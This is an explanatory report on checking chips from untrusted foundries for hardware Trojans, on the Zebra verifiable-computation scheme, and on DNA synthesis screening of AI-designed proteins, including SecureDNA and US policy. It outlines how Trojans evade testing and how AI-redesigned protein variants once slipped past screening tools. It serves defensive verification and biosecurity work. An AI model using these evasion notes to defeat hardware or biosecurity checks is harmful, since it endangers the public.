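A proof about a chip's design does not cover the chip the foundry made. The simplest check is to run the finished chip on many inputs, but this can miss a Trojan with a rare trigger. Wahby and colleagues add that an internal timer could keep a Trojan inactive until the tests are over.

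Technicians can also take a chip apart layer by layer, photograph each layer and compare the pictures with the layout. This can reveal added transistors and wires and their exact locations. But the process destroys the chip, and it is expensive and prone to error for chips with billions of transistors. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) recommends it for small numbers of suspect chips. If a foundry altered one chip in a hundred, taking apart 20 at random would find an altered one only 18 percent of the time.

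Some alterations don't show up in the pictures. Wahby and colleagues cite a Trojan by Becker and colleagues that changes only the doping of a few transistors, the traces of other elements that determine how the silicon conducts. Every transistor and wire is still in the position shown in the layout.

Electrical measurements can reveal an extra circuit without damaging the chip, because the circuit draws some power, slows some signals and changes the chip's radio emissions. Engineers compare each chip with a trusted sample, called a golden reference. They measure the sample first, then take it apart to confirm that it is clean, and use the measurements as a template for the rest. Warhead inspectors struggle to authenticate a reference item because they can't open it, but chip engineers can open theirs and check it as far as imaging allows.

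Clean chips also differ from each other. Suppose their power use varies by 2 percent, and a Trojan adds 0.01 percent. Measuring one chip many times averages out instrument noise but not the differences between chips. If every chip in a batch had the Trojan, engineers could average over the batch, but they would need 640,000 chips before the shift reached four standard deviations of that average. They would also need to know the exact average for clean chips. Wahby and colleagues cite a Trojan designed to exploit this natural variation.

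Often there is no golden reference. *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026) notes that most methods based on electromagnetic emissions need one, and proposes a statistical method that doesn't. *COVERT* mentions another approach that groups chips by their power use and flags the unusual ones. But if the foundry put the same Trojan in every chip, none would stand out.

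*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the methods available from design through manufacture and concluded that no single one gives enough protection. In their summary of the survey, Cankaya and colleagues specify that this means protection against a highly capable adversary. Such an adversary could hide a Trojan in a block of circuitry that the designer bought from another company, change the doping, or swap the silicon inside the finished package. Nobody can patch any of these changes once the chip is in use.

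Ilhan and colleagues recommend combining several methods and giving the most thorough checks to the chips that would do the most harm if compromised. They also propose neutral verifiers and ways for companies to share data without revealing trade secrets. Design checks and chip imaging complement each other well, but imaging and power measurement could both miss the same small change in doping.

### Using a chip without proving it clean

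Zebra, a system by Wahby and colleagues, lets a buyer use a chip from an untrusted foundry without searching it for Trojans. The untrusted chip, which is fast, computes each answer and proves it correct to a slower chip from a trusted foundry. The buyer accepts an answer only if the slower chip accepts the proof.

The buyer could run everything on the trusted chip, but that chip can need far more area and energy. In 2016, only five countries had top-end foundries. India's technology was 25 years behind, and Wahby and colleagues calculated that its chips were about 100 million times worse when the area they needed was multiplied by the energy they used. The buyer could also order the same chip from two untrusted foundries and compare the results, but this fails if the foundries collude.

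Zebra treats a calculation as layers of additions and multiplications. The fast chip, as prover, sends a result for the last layer. Checking that result directly would mean redoing the work, so the slow chip sends a random challenge that reduces the check to one on the layer before. It repeats this until it reaches the inputs, which it already has.

The questions work because each claim corresponds to a polynomial. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and two different polynomials of degree k agree at no more than k points. If the slow chip picks a point at random from an enormous range, a false claim will almost certainly give the wrong value there. A wrong answer passes the whole check with probability less than

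ε = (⌈log₂|y|⌉ + 5d log₂ G) / |F|,

where |y| is the number of outputs, d the number of layers, G the number of operations in each layer, and |F| the size of the range. With 1,024 outputs, 20 layers of 1,024 operations and a range of about 2⁶³, that is about one in nine million billion. The bound holds whatever the foundry put in the fast chip and however much computing power it has, and a correct answer with an honest proof always passes.

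The slow chip's work grows with d log₂ G, plus the number of inputs and outputs, instead of with d × G. In the example, d × G is 20,480 and d log₂ G is 200. But each step of checking takes much more work than one operation, so the method saves work only in large calculations. A trusted machine must also prepare data for the slow chip in advance, and the operator receives this data on a hard drive from time to time.

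Wahby and colleagues estimated performance from simulations and a detailed model, assuming that the trusted chip used technology from the 1990s and the untrusted one was state of the art. For large cases of a transform common in signal processing, the pair performed two to three times better than the trusted chip alone. In one of these cases, the trusted chip used 17,000 microjoules for its calculations and the untrusted chip used 150. For the method to be worthwhile, the trusted technology must be more than a decade behind, and the calculation must consist naturally of tens of thousands of additions and multiplications. A simple task such as adding up invoices is better done on the trusted chip alone.

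The range of useful cases may have widened since 2016. Proving a calculation with the systems that existed then took at least 100,000 times as much work as doing it, while Solberg's Sable now takes about 50 times as long as the language model it checks. But the 50-fold figure covers only the prover, and Zebra's test also includes the verifier's work.

The fast chip may contain a Trojan even when every answer is right. It could stop answering or transmit secrets by radio. Wahby and colleagues therefore assume that the buyer isolates the fast chip from everything except the slow chip, perhaps with shielding and a separate power supply, and can shut the system down if the fast chip behaves abnormally. The buyer still has to trust the slow chip, but its design is largely independent of the calculation, so one carefully checked design can be reused for many calculations.

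### Screening DNA orders

To make an AI-designed protein, a laboratory usually orders DNA that encodes it. Companies that make DNA can screen the order by comparing it with known sequences of concern, such as those linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If part of the order resembles one of these sequences, the company investigates the order and the customer before making the DNA.

This assumes that proteins with similar functions have similar sequences. That holds fairly well in nature, where related proteins usually descend from a common ancestor, but it is less reliable for AI-designed proteins. *Generative AI for Biosciences* (2025) gives a harmless example, a green fluorescent protein called esmGFP. Its sequence differs greatly from those of natural proteins, yet experiments confirmed that it glows.

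*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) found that the screening tools then in use could not reliably detect AI-redesigned versions of proteins of concern. The developers updated the tools, which then flagged about 97 percent of the versions most likely to still work.

The study dealt with variants of known proteins. A harmful protein unlike any known one would match nothing in the database, and an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre calls predicting such proteins a significant future challenge. Designers of AI tools could help by marking what their tools produce. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind prototype that watermarks AI-generated proteins without degrading their function. A screener could use a watermark to identify where a design came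 from, but a missing watermark would prove little, since natural proteins and those from other tools don't have one. The prototype also shows that a working protein can carry a hidden message.

### Checking an order without revealing it

When a customer's sequence is screened against a list of hazards, the sequence may be a trade secret, and making the list public could help an attacker. SecureDNA, a free screening system launched in 2022, keeps both private.

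The DNA company's software cuts the order into every possible overlapping piece of a fixed length. For example, a 1,000-letter order gives 971 pieces of 30 letters each. According to SecureDNA's description, quoted in LCGSCO's *Safeguarding DNA synthesis*, the system turns each piece into a cryptographic hash and looks it up in a database of hashed hazards. Several separate machines must take part in computing each hash, and none of them receives the sequence.

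In a simplified version, the company converts a piece into a number h, picks a secret random number r and sends hʳ to the machines. Each machine raises hʳ to the power of its own secret key and returns the result. The company multiplies the replies together and cancels out r, which leaves hᵏ, where k is the sum of the keys. The machines receive only hʳ, which looks random, and nobody knows k. With an ordinary hash, anyone who copied the database could test guesses against it in private, but here every guess has to go through the machines, which can limit the number of requests.

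The lookup finds only exact matches, so the database must also list any variants the system should catch. Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues analysed SecureDNA's protocols with formal methods and found two structural weaknesses, and SecureDNA adopted their recommended fix. The analysis concerns the exchange of messages, so it can't show that the hazard list is complete. Outsiders can't check the list because it is secret.

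### The rules in force

On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a new national policy on DNA screening. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the policy replaces a 2024 framework and takes full effect in October 2027. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the sequence). Benchtop machines that print DNA in a laboratory must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

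The National Institute of Standards and Technology will verify the screening tools and try to defeat them. This is an improvement, because the earlier system relied on suppliers' own statements.

The policy does not cover private laboratories that take no federal money, so a supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for screening. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that in June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in an open letter asking for a law. Bills are before both houses of Congress. The European Commission has included screening in a biotechnology bill, according to ARI (2026). Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American rules could spread without a treaty if foreign suppliers had to follow them to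 sell in the United States.

### Specifications and living cells

Chips and proteins are hard to check for almost opposite reasons. Engineers can state exactly what an adding circuit should do and prove that a design does it, but they struggle to find out what the foundry built. A laboratory can sequence a small part of a DNA delivery and compare it with the order letter by letter, so the buyer can be confident that the right molecule arrived but still not know everything it does.

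No specification lists every effect a new protein should and should not have in a living body. Software can predict some of these effects, and experiments can measure others. The software usually learns from proteins that people have already studied, so its predictions are least certain for the most novel designs. The experiment on esmGFP showed that the protein glows, but to rule out a harmful effect, somebody has to think of it and test for it under the right conditions.

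The buyer of a protein also can't copy Zebra's approach of leaving the design unproven and checking each result. Zebra's slow chip can reject a wrong answer before anyone uses it, but a protein acts directly on a cell, so its effect has already happened by the time anyone can measure it.
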